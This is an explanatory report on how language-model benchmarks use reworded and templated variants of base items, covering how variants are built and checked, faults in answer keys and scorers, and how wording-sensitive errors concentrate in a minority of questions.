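# Testing language models with reworded questions, and the few base items that distort the results

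## Base items, templates and rewordings

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share of questions it gets right. Most benchmarks contain each question in only one wording. Some designers also produce reworded versions of each question and check whether the model's answer stays the same. If it changes, the original score depended partly on a lucky or unlucky choice of words. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), lists sensitivity to the wording of the prompt (the text a model receives) as one of seven dimensions of robustness. Resistance to deliberate attack is another, but this report deals with harmless rewordings that an ordinary user might produce without thinking.

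### One question and three variants

A base item is the original question, scenario or statement. A variant is a reworded version of it, and a perturbation is the change that makes the variant. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The table shortens the texts, and the answers come from Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model.

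| Version | Text, shortened | Phi-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base item | Book one is 31 mm thick and book two 50 mm. Book three is 5 mm thinner than book two. Book four is double book one. What is the total? | 188 mm (correct) |
| Polite variant | The same facts, after "Would you be so kind as to…" | 188 mm (correct) |
| Variant with renamed books | The same facts, with "next" for the second book and "following" for the third | 188 mm (correct) |
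| Variant with added questions | Asks for the difference between books two and three, then for book three, and only at the end for the total | Not enough information (marked wrong) |

The item error rate is the share of a base item's variants that the model gets wrong, so it always depends on which variants researchers choose to write. Here it is one in three. Thakur and colleagues also print a fourth variant, which describes the shelf as an artwork in the reader's studio. Phi-4 solved it, so including it lowers the rate to one in four.

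Designers usually produce variants from a template instead of writing them one at a time. A template is either a fixed text with slots or a fixed pattern of rewording ("make the request polite") that they can apply to every base item. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) set out CheckList, an early and influential method for testing language software with templates. One of its templates is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." A program fills the slots from lists of words such as "didn't", "love" and "food" and writes out every combination, so ten fillers per slot give a thousand sentences.

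### Four things that can change

The simplest perturbation changes the values in the slots, such as names, cities or numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced place names in tweets to airlines, changing Cuba to Canada, for example, and ran both versions through Google's sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 20.8 per cent of cases. GSM-Symbolic, a later benchmark, uses the same kind of slots in school mathematics problems.

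A designer can also change an item's wording while keeping its facts the same. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on changes to vocabulary and sentence structure separately. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general and specialist knowledge, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points, while changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.64.

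The instruction around the item tells the model what to do with it. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) defines an instruction template as a string with placeholders for the test samples. The whole item goes into the slot, which differs slightly from CheckList's use of "template", where the slots lie inside the item.

The remaining differences are in format, such as a colon or a dash after "Answer", capitals or lower case, and options labelled A, B, C or I, II, III. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt as an underlying question plus one choice on each of five dimensions. There are 6 ways of labelling the options, 7 separators between them, 6 orders, 13 phrasings of the instruction, and either no worked examples or five. That makes 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 possible variants of each base item, and the collection has 7,800 base items.

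It is not settled which of these changes hurts performance most. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that surface changes hurt performance more than paraphrases written by a language model, and that commercial frontier models were about as susceptible as open ones.

### Changes that keep the answer and changes that don't

A perturbation is meaning-preserving if it leaves the task and its correct answer unchanged. Calling the second book "the next book" is meaning-preserving, but making the first book 40 mm thick changes the answer, because the fourth book becomes 80 mm thick and the total becomes 215 mm. Such a variant is still usable, but the designer must compute a new answer for it, or a model that reasons correctly will be marked wrong.

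Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish invariance tests from directional expectation tests. In an invariance test, the prediction should stay the same when the input changes. In a directional expectation test, it should change in a specified way, or at least not move in the wrong direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet directed at an airline shouldn't make the predicted sentiment more positive. If someone changes England to Turkey in only one of two matching questions about population, the model should no longer classify the questions as duplicates.

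A rewording must keep the original answer, but this is hard to check. Thakur and colleagues had a second language model check each candidate by asking whether a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer. "Half an hour" may replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" may not replace "8 days". That seems like the right question to ask, but the variant that Phi-4 failed, as printed with an ellipsis in the middle, contains only questions and none of the measurements. If the full text also lacks them, "not enough information" was the correct reply and the variant was faulty. Thakur and colleagues did not measure how well their automatic checks agree with human judgment.

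Kostić and colleagues give another doubtful example. Their base item asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changes that option to "Ladder of necessities". The substitution is defensible word by word, but it removes the name of the theory. They had instructed the rewriting model to keep specialist terms. Some of the 7.72-point loss may therefore come from rewording that made the questions worse, though one printed example isn't enough to estimate how much.

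### What counts as an error

In ordinary marking, an error is an answer that doesn't match the answer key. Ribeiro and colleagues took a broader notion of error from "behavioural testing" in software engineering, which checks a program's inputs and outputs without examining its internal workings. The tester states in advance how a change in the input should affect the output, if at all, and any departure from that is a failure. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that such a test checks whether two outputs stand in the expected relation, not whether either is correct.

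One advantage is that the tester needs no answer key. If a classifier rates a tweet about Cuba neutral and the same tweet about Canada negative, it has made an error, and the tester doesn't have to decide which rating was right. The same reasoning works for base items that have no agreed answer, such as questions about attitudes or moral dilemmas. A change of answer between two presentations that should receive the same one is called a flip and counts as a failure.

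Invariance tests also have a drawback, because they check only whether a model's answers match. A model that answers 190 mm to every version of the book problem passes, whether or not that is correct. A model that gets the original wrong and a variant right fails, even though its accuracy improved on the variant. An item error rate therefore means little unless the designer says whether the model was expected to give the correct answer or only the same answer.

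### Two kinds of sensitive base item

A base item is sensitive if a model's answers or error rate change sharply under perturbations that should not matter. This definition covers two kinds of item. An original-only item is one that the model answers correctly as written but gets wrong under nearly every rewording. An unstable item is one that the model answers correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others, with no consistent result.

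A hard item is different from both. Habba and colleagues computed a success rate for each base item, which is one minus the item error rate, and found items that a model got wrong under every prompt they tried. They point out that models are less sensitive to the prompt on such items, because the result never varies.

The amount of scatter among an item's variants can reveal unstable items but not original-only items. If a fraction *p* of the variants fail, the variance of the right-or-wrong marks is *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.5, typical of an unstable item, the variance is 0.25, the maximum. At *p* = 0.95, typical of an original-only item, it is 0.0475, the same as for a hard item with the same error rate. The designer can tell an original-only item from a hard one only by comparing the variants with the original wording, so the result on the original has to be recorded separately.

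Thakur and colleagues sort base items into four groups by whether the model answers the original and its variants correctly. Stable-correct items are right in every version, and stable-incorrect items are wrong in every version. Negative drift means the model is right on the original but wrong on at least one variant, and positive drift means it is wrong on the original but right on at least one variant. For Phi-4 on GSM8K, their figures work out to 38.2 per cent stable-correct, 0.8 per cent stable-incorrect, 55.2 per cent negative drift and 5.8 per cent positive drift.

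More than half the problems fell into the negative-drift group, but a single failure is enough to put a problem there, and the study averaged about twenty variants per problem. If every variant had an independent 4 per cent chance of failing, about 56 per cent of problems (1 − 0.96²⁰) would show at least one failure, even if none were especially sensitive to rewording. The group can therefore include original-only items, unstable items and items that failed only once, and the item error rate is needed to tell them apart. Sampling noise, the variation in a model's answers when someone repeats exactly the same prompt, can also cause flips. Thakur and colleagues guarded against it by running the models at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next word each time.

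### From one prompt per task to many

Researchers first established the problem for whole tasks. Until about 2023, they usually chose one prompt for a task, ran every model on it and published the result, often without the prompt. Two papers published in 2024 made this practice hard to defend.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the format of prompts. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts by changing separators, spacing, capitals and list labels, and applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They defined the spread as a model's accuracy on a task under its best format minus its accuracy under its worst. With just ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. With 320 formats per task and a larger model, LLaMA-2-70B, the spread on one task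 reached 87.6 points. In a task about recognising stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so no single format could serve as a standard.

Mizrahi and colleagues did the same for the wording of instructions on a larger scale, with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. A language model wrote most of the paraphrases, and human annotators removed the faulty ones. Tiny edits had large effects, and not always in the same direction. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the score of Flan-T5-XL, a bigger model of the same family, by 46. In 15 of 25 tasks, they also found two valid paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. They recommended reporting a model's average or its best result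 over many instructions, depending on what the reader needs the number for.

Both papers worked mainly with task averages. The results for one model can be pictured as a grid, with a row for each base item, a column for each prompt, and a tick wherever the model was right. The spread is calculated from the column averages, and so are the average and the maximum that Mizrahi and colleagues propose. The item error rate is calculated along a row, and column averages give almost no information about rows. If accuracy falls by ten points between two columns, a tenth of the items may have gone from right to wrong, or a quarter may have done so while others went from wrong to right. Two columns can even have the same average with ticks in different places. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless text in front of questions. GPT-4.1's average on one test did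 not change, but its accuracy on single questions shifted by 4.3 points on average.

Later work extends the case against relying on one prompt to individual questions. *Measured or Real?* (2026) covers 2,365 easy science questions, each under 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples. It treats each combination as a repeat measurement of how hard a question is for a given model, and computes the reliability of that measurement on a scale from 0 to 1. With one combination, reliability was at most 0.65 for every model. When results were averaged over all 32, reliability was at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance.

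## Writing templates whose variants keep the right answer

Averaging over many variants only helps if the answer key is right for every one. Variants with new numbers need new answers, and working out thousands by hand is slow, so the template usually includes a formula for the answer. *LPDS* (2026) distinguishes these symbolic templates from ordinary ones, which only swap words. A symbolic template also encodes the logic of the solution, so its variants differ in wording and numbers but share the same reasoning.

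### A small template

A base item might read, "A baker makes 50 rolls, keeps 2 for herself and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does she fill?" The answer is 8. To make a template, the designer replaces the three numbers with slots *n*, *k* and *m* and writes the answer as (*n* − *k*)/*m*. Each slot then needs a range. A careless designer might allow any whole number from 1 to 99 in all three.

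| Rolls made (*n*) | Rolls kept (*k*) | Bag size (*m*) | Formula gives | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 6 | 8 | The base item |
| 12 | 30 | 6 | −3 | Impossible: she keeps more rolls than she made |
| 50 | 3 | 6 | 7.83 | Ambiguous: 7 full bags, or 8 if the last one counts |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | Valid, but much easier than the original |

The template therefore needs two constraints: *n* must be larger than *k*, and *m* must divide *n* − *k* exactly.

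Intermediate values need checking as well as the final answer. In an example from Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Fabian buys 5 kg of apples at $2 a kilo and 3 packs of sugar, each $1 cheaper than a kilo of apples, so he pays $13. If the sugar is $3 cheaper instead, the total is $7, which looks plausible, but a pack of sugar costs minus $1. Yang and colleagues wrote constraints for each template by hand and applied them to intermediate values too, so in this case the price of sugar has to be positive.

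Constraints can rule out most combinations. If the baker makes 20 to 59 rolls, keeps 1 to 5 and packs the rest in bags of 4 to 8, there are 1,000 combinations, but only 177 leave no rolls over. Fifty random draws from those 177 would give about 44 different questions and six repeats. Small bags are also more common among the 177, with 50 combinations using bags of four and only 25 using bags of eight.

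It's often neater to work backwards by choosing the number of bags, the bag size and the rolls kept, then computing how many rolls the baker made. Qian, Wan and colleagues did something similar in *VarBench* (2024) for a question about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. Their language model had proposed any whole number from 1 to 100 for the blue fibre. An odd number would make the amount of white fibre a fraction, so they instead doubled a whole number from 1 to 50. In *EngTrace* (2025), code redraws the values for an engineering problem until the scenario is physically possible, then produces the question and the answer from the same computation.

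The formula needs checking as well, and testing it only on the original numbers can miss errors. Suppose a program fails to subtract the rolls the baker keeps, and simply divides *n* by *m* and drops the remainder. For the base item it gets 8.33 and returns 8, which is right. But it would mislabel 28 of the 177 valid variants, those in which she keeps enough rolls to fill a bag. With 45 rolls, 5 kept and bags of 5, for example, the answer is 8 and the program returns 9.

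### How GSM-Symbolic was checked

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. For each template they marked the variables, gave each one a range and wrote down the conditions that keep the question and answer correct. Many combinations failed the conditions, so they widened the number ranges slightly to get enough variants. They generated 50 variants of each template and arranged the resulting 5,000 questions as 50 sets, each containing one variant of every base item.

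Their automatic checks confirmed that no original value was left in the template, that the original values met the conditions, and that the formula reproduced the original answer. People then read ten random variants per template. After running all the models, they rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

That last rule catches faults that the other checks miss. The baker's faulty program would pass the automatic checks, and a reviewer who reads ten random variants has about a one-in-six chance of seeing none of the 28 mislabelled ones. But the scorer marks correct answers to those 28 as wrong, so hardly any model would match the key, and the rule would send the question back for review.

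The rule fails when a question is faulty but models guess what the designer meant. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case among the GSM-Symbolic variants. A man catches six cod, but the question gives only the weights of the first, second and last, then asks what he earns at €2 a kilo. A model that uses only the three given weights gets €246, which is presumably also the answer in the key. The number of fish should not have been a slot, because it has to match the number of weights in the text.

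### What GSM-Symbolic found

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o1-preview. Scores varied across the 50 sets, although only names and numbers differed. Gemma2-9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the gap was around 15. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the 100 original questions was above the centre of the distribution of scores on the 50 sets. Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0 to 79.1 per cent and o1-preview from 96.0 to 92.7, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.0 to 94.9. Changing the names alone had less effect than changing the numbers.

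In the full results, five base models have exactly the same GSM-Symbolic average and standard deviation as their instruction-tuned versions, which looks like a copying error.

A further experiment added an irrelevant clause to each question. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Models tended to subtract the five. On questions of this kind, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent and o1-preview's to 77.4 per cent. Some of the added clauses are less clearly irrelevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The donation is meant to be irrelevant, but a reader could reasonably wonder whether the question is about the food that remains.

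Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised from these results that current models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. Others have challenged this hypothesis. Notably, Ivanova and colleagues argued that several of the differences are not statistically significant and that the variants contain larger numbers.

Newer models also respond differently to variants. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on two fresh variants of each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Average accuracy was 94.85 per cent on the originals and 95.20 on the variants. On variants of AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy fell from 84.46 to 70.25 per cent, and every model did worse. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to familiarity with the original problems, because accuracy fell only about one point on a less widely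 used set that is at least as hard. That seems reasonable, but their confidence interval for the AIME drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, reflects variation among the 16 models and not among the 30 problems, so a few problems could still account for much of the drop.

### Letting a language model write the templates

Writing templates by hand limits a designer to a few hundred base items. Qian and colleagues had a language model write them for all the GSM8K test questions. For each question, the model extracted the variables, rewrote the text with placeholders and supplied a function to compute the answer. Experts checked that the three parts matched and that the function reproduced the original answer.

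The model also proposed the ranges, which were harder to check because a program can't easily test whether a range makes sense. Human checkers changed about 60 per cent of them. The experts also corrected 15 per cent of the functions and found seven questions whose original GSM8K answers were wrong, so it's worth checking a base item before building on it.

For multiple-choice questions, Qian and colleagues kept the question and replaced the options, using lists of up to ten right and ten wrong alternatives. One question asks which technology is the most recent. The right alternatives they print include "electric car", and the wrong ones include "radio". But inventors were building electric cars in the 1880s, before radio, so a variant that offers both could have the wrong answer marked as correct. They had experts check such lists, but an option can be right against one set of alternatives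 and wrong against another, so the designer has to check each combination.

Two years later, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5 write a template, a generator of valid values and a program to compute the answer for each base item. This cost about $100 for the whole GSM8K test set. If a template failed the automatic checks, GPT-5 tried again, up to 20 times. Six auditors with science PhDs then solved 209 new variants of competition problems without seeing the code, and accepted all of them. With 95 per cent confidence, this puts the error rate below 1.4 per cent, or below 2.0 per cent if each of the 149 templates counts once. The higher figure is safer, since a faulty template can spoil many variants.

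The results were worse when the model changed the calculation to make problems harder. Auditors initially accepted only 1,733 of 2,299. Some answer programs mishandled the boundary between whole numbers and fractions, some questions could be read two ways, and some values made a problem that was meant to be hard trivial. These faults don't stop a program from running, so only a person who solved the problem was likely to notice them.

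### Keeping the difficulty the same

A variant can have a correct answer key and still be much harder than the base item. Yang and colleagues measured this with 250 templates, generating 1,000 variants of each with numbers from 1 to 99 and another 1,000 with numbers up to 9,999. Llama-3.1-70B solved 97.2 per cent of the base items, 88.8 per cent of the variants with small numbers and 52.1 per cent of those with large ones.

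They also sorted the errors automatically by having a language model rewrite each solution with letters in place of numbers, then checking whether the resulting formula was right. Across six models, pure calculation errors made up 25 per cent of errors on base items, 59 per cent on the small-number variants and about 72 per cent on the large-number ones. Reasoning errors also became more common, so arithmetic doesn't account for all the extra failures. Models may well have learned from the base items, which came from GSM8K's training set, and this could explain part of the first drop.

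Changing the numbers in a question can make the arithmetic harder even when the steps stay the same. In an example from Qian and colleagues, Marisa gets $5 a day, buys four lollipops at 25 cents each and saves the change for 5 days, which gives $20. In the variant, she gets $68 a day, buys five lollipops at 52 cents each and saves for 76 days, which gives $4,970.40, a sum few people would do in their heads. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.6 to 62.1 per cent on their GSM8K variants, but hardly changed on GSM-Symbolic, where the number ranges stayed close to the originals. The two studies also used different prompts, so the number ranges may not explain all of the difference.

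New values can change the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. In *EngTrace*, the values can decide which physical regime applies and therefore which equation the solver needs. This is useful for testing engineering knowledge, but variants of one template can then be different problems. A high item error rate might only mean that the model doesn't know one of the equations.

Unrealistic values are a smaller problem. Yang and colleagues let an apple cost more than $1,000, because requiring strictly realistic values would have left some templates with too few variants. They checked a sample of solutions and found that the odd prices rarely affected the reasoning.

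### Changing the story and keeping the numbers

A designer can avoid computing new answers by keeping the numbers and rewriting everything else. Singh and colleagues did this for the 100 base items behind GSM-Symbolic. In one method, they gave a language model only the worked answer and asked it to write a matching question. In the other, they gave it the question and asked it to change the facts but not the numbers, so a spreading plague might become a spreading rumour.

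A program rejected rewrites whose numbers didn't match the original, and GPT-4o judged whether the original answer was still correct. Another step removed rewrites too similar to the original or to each other. Human reviewers then removed the last faulty ones, leaving 685 of about 1,000 rewrites.

Averaged over 14 models, accuracy on these 685 questions was 2.29 points lower than on the originals. Simple paraphrases of the originals lowered accuracy by 1.17 points and the GSM-Symbolic variants by 2.36, so changing the story had about the same effect as changing the names and numbers. Changing all three lowered accuracy by 4.02 points, slightly less than the sum of the two separate drops.

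The larger drops that Singh and colleagues report depend on a further filter. They gave the rewrites to three other models and removed some or all of those that all three had solved. The average drop is 2.29 points without the filter, 4.02 at the medium setting, and 12.00 at the strictest. The paper uses the medium setting for its main results, and the strictest leaves only 111 rewrites. But a designer who discards easy variants and keeps the easy originals will find a drop even if rewriting makes no difference. The unfiltered figure is therefore the better estimate of the effect of rewriting, though the filter is a good way to collect hard questions.

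A reworded question can have a different answer even when its numbers stay the same. In one version of a shopping problem, a man goes to a store with $1,100, buys four packs of crackers at 25 cents each and some pretzels at $1 each, and has $11 left, so he bought 1,088 pretzels. In another version, Priya "spent $1100", bought four fruit baskets at 25 cents each and some vegetable baskets at $1 each, and had 1 per cent of her money left as change. If she spent the full $1,100, she bought 1,099 vegetable baskets, not 1,088. Singh and colleagues say this version is often harder for models because the remainder is a percentage. Some models marked wrong may have answered 1,099, which is correct if the question is read literally.

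One question outside mathematics originally asked when Emily could have visited a soccer field, and the answer was "2pm to 8pm". The rewritten question asks for the period covered by a restaurant's happy hour and dinner, which is 2pm to 10pm according to the text. Of the four options, "2pm to 8pm" is still the closest, but it isn't correct.

Rewriting can also make a question easier. In one GSM8K problem, the task is to work out how much a man earned in April from his weekly schedule and weekly bonuses, but the number of weeks to count isn't given. Models did better on a rewrite that specified four weeks. An improvement like this is evidence that the base item is flawed, which is a reason to record improvements as well as declines.

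### Variants that change nothing

Sometimes a bug keeps the perturbation from reaching the model. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded what went wrong while they tested five safety benchmarks with reworded items on two small open models. One perturbation was meant to change the labels on the answer options. The code stored the new label style, but the function that built the prompts didn't read it. They fixed that function, but the scorer used another one, in a different file, that had the same fault.

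Judging by the repaired function, only 0.2 per cent of format changes left the prompt unchanged for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and 1.8 per cent for BBQ, a test of social bias. But none of the format changes altered the prompts that the scorer actually used for either test.

The same problem appeared elsewhere. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyping sentence and a less stereotyping version of it. The edits changed the question field, but the scorer uses only the two sentences, so five of the six perturbation methods had no effect. A rule for restructuring sentences relied on trigger phrases that most of the questions lacked, so it left between 57 and 93 per cent of the texts unchanged.

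Such failures make a model look robust. Without sampling noise, an unchanged prompt can't produce a flip, so if a share *s* of the variants are unchanged, the measured flip rate is (1 − *s*) times the rate among the changed variants. With *s* at 0.83, as for CrowS-Pairs, a flip rate of 30 per cent among the changed variants would be measured as about 5 per cent.

Li and colleagues propose that an audit should pass only if fewer than 20 per cent of its perturbations leave the text unchanged. That threshold is probably too lenient for finding sensitive base items, because the unchanged texts may all belong to items without trigger phrases, and those items would then look stable. It's better to count unchanged variants separately for each base item.

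The program that extracts answers from a model's replies can also fail. On TruthfulQA, one project's original program found a valid answer in only 44 per cent of one model's replies and counted the rest as errors. A perturbation that altered the style of the replies could therefore change the score without changing the model's answers. Repairs to other faults then introduced a new one that made the program fall back on the same label for most items, so every measured effect of rewording was exactly zero. An exact zero is suspicious because a broken scorer can also produce it. These examples come from a single project with two models, so they don't show how common such faults are.

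### Questions turned round by accident

Polarity is whether a question asks for the true statement or the false one, or whether "yes" means approval or disapproval. If a rewording reverses the polarity but the answer key stays the same, the scorer marks correct answers as wrong. One template in JudgeSense, a benchmark for language models used as judges, reversed the polarity in this way.

The scoring can also be wrong. Li and colleagues' code for CrowS-Pairs marked the stereotyping sentence as the correct choice. One model therefore got an accuracy of 0.99, which looked like excellent fairness, by preferring the stereotype almost every time.

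Changing the numbers in a template can also reverse a comparison. "How much more do the loaves cost than the muffins?" works at $9 a loaf and $3 a muffin. If the program draws $3 for the loaves and $9 for the muffins, the formula gives a negative number, and a correct response that the muffins cost more will probably be marked wrong. The designer can require the loaves to cost more, or ask for the difference in price.

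### A checklist for templates

| Check | On the template | On the finished variants |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Run the formula on the original numbers and on extreme ones. For multiple choice, check the options together. | Have someone solve a random sample without seeing the key. Review every question that fewer than two models get right. |
| Polarity | Look for words such as "not", "more" and "cheaper", and ask whether any slot value reverses them. | Feed one answer known to be right and one known to be wrong through the scorer for each template. |
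| Solvability | Write constraints for intermediate values as well as the final answer. Fix any number that must match the rest of the text. | Ask a reader who hasn't seen the original whether the question has exactly one answer. |
| Difficulty | Keep the size of the numbers and the number of steps close to the original. | Compare both with the base item, and report much harder variants separately. |
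| Changed text | Trace each slot or edit to the text that the scorer uses. | Compare the exact prompts, and count unchanged and duplicate variants for each base item. |

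## How errors are spread across base items

Suppose a benchmark has 100 base items with 20 sound variants each, and a model gets 200 of the 2,000 variants wrong. The error rate is 10 per cent whether the model fails two variants of every item or all twenty variants of ten items. In the first case, rewording affects every item slightly, while in the second it leaves ninety items unaffected. The ten items could also just be hard, so the model's results on the original wording matter too. Real results tend to look more like the second case, although the most striking figure supporting this is weaker evidence than it seems.

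### Meaningless text in front of the question

Zhang and colleagues made the most careful measurements, in the experiment with meaningless text described earlier. They generated 10,000 pseudo-words, such as "grfogdm", by joining random letters and discarding anything common in English. From these they built ten filler texts of 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and placed them in front of the questions. They used 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), plus 190 from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Eight models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, answered them with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

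The filler could hurt or help. Asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 gave the correct answer, 20, without filler but answered 19 with it. Another question describes a saw with $13 in direct costs and $10 in overhead, and asks for the lowest price that avoids a short-term loss. GPT-5.4 answered $23 without filler and $13 with it. The correct answer is $13 because the overhead doesn't depend on whether the saw sells.

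Single answers like these prove little, because the models ran at temperature 1, where answers vary anyway. So Zhang and colleagues collected 20 answers to each question without filler, and two with each of the ten texts, which makes another 20. Let *s*ᵢ₀ be the probability that a model answers question *i* correctly without filler, and *s*ᵢⱼ the probability with filler text *j*. The change for that question is

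Δᵢ = (*s*ᵢ₁ + … + *s*ᵢ₁₀)/10 − *s*ᵢ₀.

The ordinary average of Δᵢ over all *N* questions is the change in the benchmark score. Two further measures describe what the average hides:

- Instability = (1/*N*) Σ |Δᵢ|, the average size of the change regardless of direction.
- Worst-tail degradation = −(1/*m*) Σ Δᵢ, summed over the *m* questions with the lowest Δᵢ, where *m* is a tenth of *N*, rounded up.

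If the scores on eight out of ten questions stay the same, one rises by 40 points and one falls by 40, then the average change is 0, instability is 8 points and worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

Both measures are above zero even when the filler has no effect. If a model gets a question right exactly half the time, two batches of 20 answers will differ by 12.5 points on average through chance alone. Instability counts that difference whether the score rises or falls, and worst-tail degradation selects the questions where chance lowered the score most.

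Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a noise floor. For each question they drew two simulated batches from the real answers without filler, labelled one "without filler" and the other "with filler", and computed the two measures. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average from the observed values. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the observed instability was 4.6 points and the floor was 2.2, so the corrected instability was 2.4. For Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, the worst tenth lost 65.3 points before correction and 53.2 after it.

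The table gives some of the corrected results, in percentage points except for the accuracy column.

| Model and test | Accuracy without filler (%) | Average change | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
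| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

In 21 of the 32 combinations of model and test, average accuracy changed by no more than one point. The last row also shows little change, but the model there gets only 3.8 per cent of questions right, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

### How much of the tail is noise

On MMLU-Pro, the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of the questions together supplied 88.3 per cent of the total absolute change. The published noise floors for MMLU-Pro imply that these two tenths would supply roughly 85 to 100 per cent of the change, depending on the model, even if the filler had no effect, so the figure can't show that the filler's own effect is concentrated in a few questions. Noise alone produces this pattern because a model gets most questions right every time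 or wrong every time, and only the uncertain minority change when the test is repeated.

A second analysis by Zhang and colleagues shows more convincingly that the losses are concentrated in a small share of the questions. They split the answers in half, used one half to pick the worst tenth of the questions, and measured those questions' loss on the other half, so that luck in the first half couldn't inflate the result. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the selected tenth still lost 29.0 points. That alone would lower the overall score by 2.9 points, but it fell by only 2.1, so the other nine tenths must have improved slightly on average.

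The split-sample losses are larger than the noise-corrected ones in 31 of the 32 combinations, which suggests that subtracting the noise floor removes somewhat too much. The split-sample loss for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA is 61.7 points, but the tail has only 19 questions, so the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 40.0 to 74.8.

### From filler to rewording

This experiment adds irrelevant text without changing the question, so its results apply to rewording only by analogy. One advantage over rewording is that a faulty variant cannot explain a failure.

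In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested actual paraphrases. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500 (a set of competition problems), and discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that each remaining paraphrase asked for the same thing as the original, and a separate language model checked that the two implied each other. Thirteen models answered without random sampling, so sampling noise shouldn't account for the differences.

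Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9 per cent on the original TruthfulQA questions, and got the same score when Faghih and colleagues took the majority verdict across all versions of each question. Yet the majority verdict differed from the original verdict on 23.1 per cent of the questions, with equal numbers changing from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

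They also counted how many questions received conflicting labels across their versions. These are the figures for GSM8K.

| Model | Accuracy on the originals (%) | Problems with conflicting labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 77.8 | 34.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 90.8 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 15.1 |

A single odd answer puts a problem in the last column, but the GPT-4.1 row is still good evidence that errors are concentrated in some problems. GPT-4.1 got 10.3 per cent of all versions wrong, and each problem had about nine versions. If those errors had been spread at random, nearly two thirds of the problems would have had at least one. At most about 21 per cent did. This upper limit adds the 15.1 per cent with conflicting labels to the 6.0 per cent that GPT-4.1 got wrong in the original wording, since it might have got those wrong in every version.

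For the weakest model it would be misleading to speak of a handful of sensitive items, since nearly half the problems received conflicting labels.

On SimpleQA, Qwen-3 1.7B got about 1 per cent of the questions right, yet 47.2 per cent received conflicting labels. The grading has a third label, "not attempted", so most of these conflicts must be between answering wrongly and declining to answer, rather than between right and wrong answers. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the designer wants to measure.

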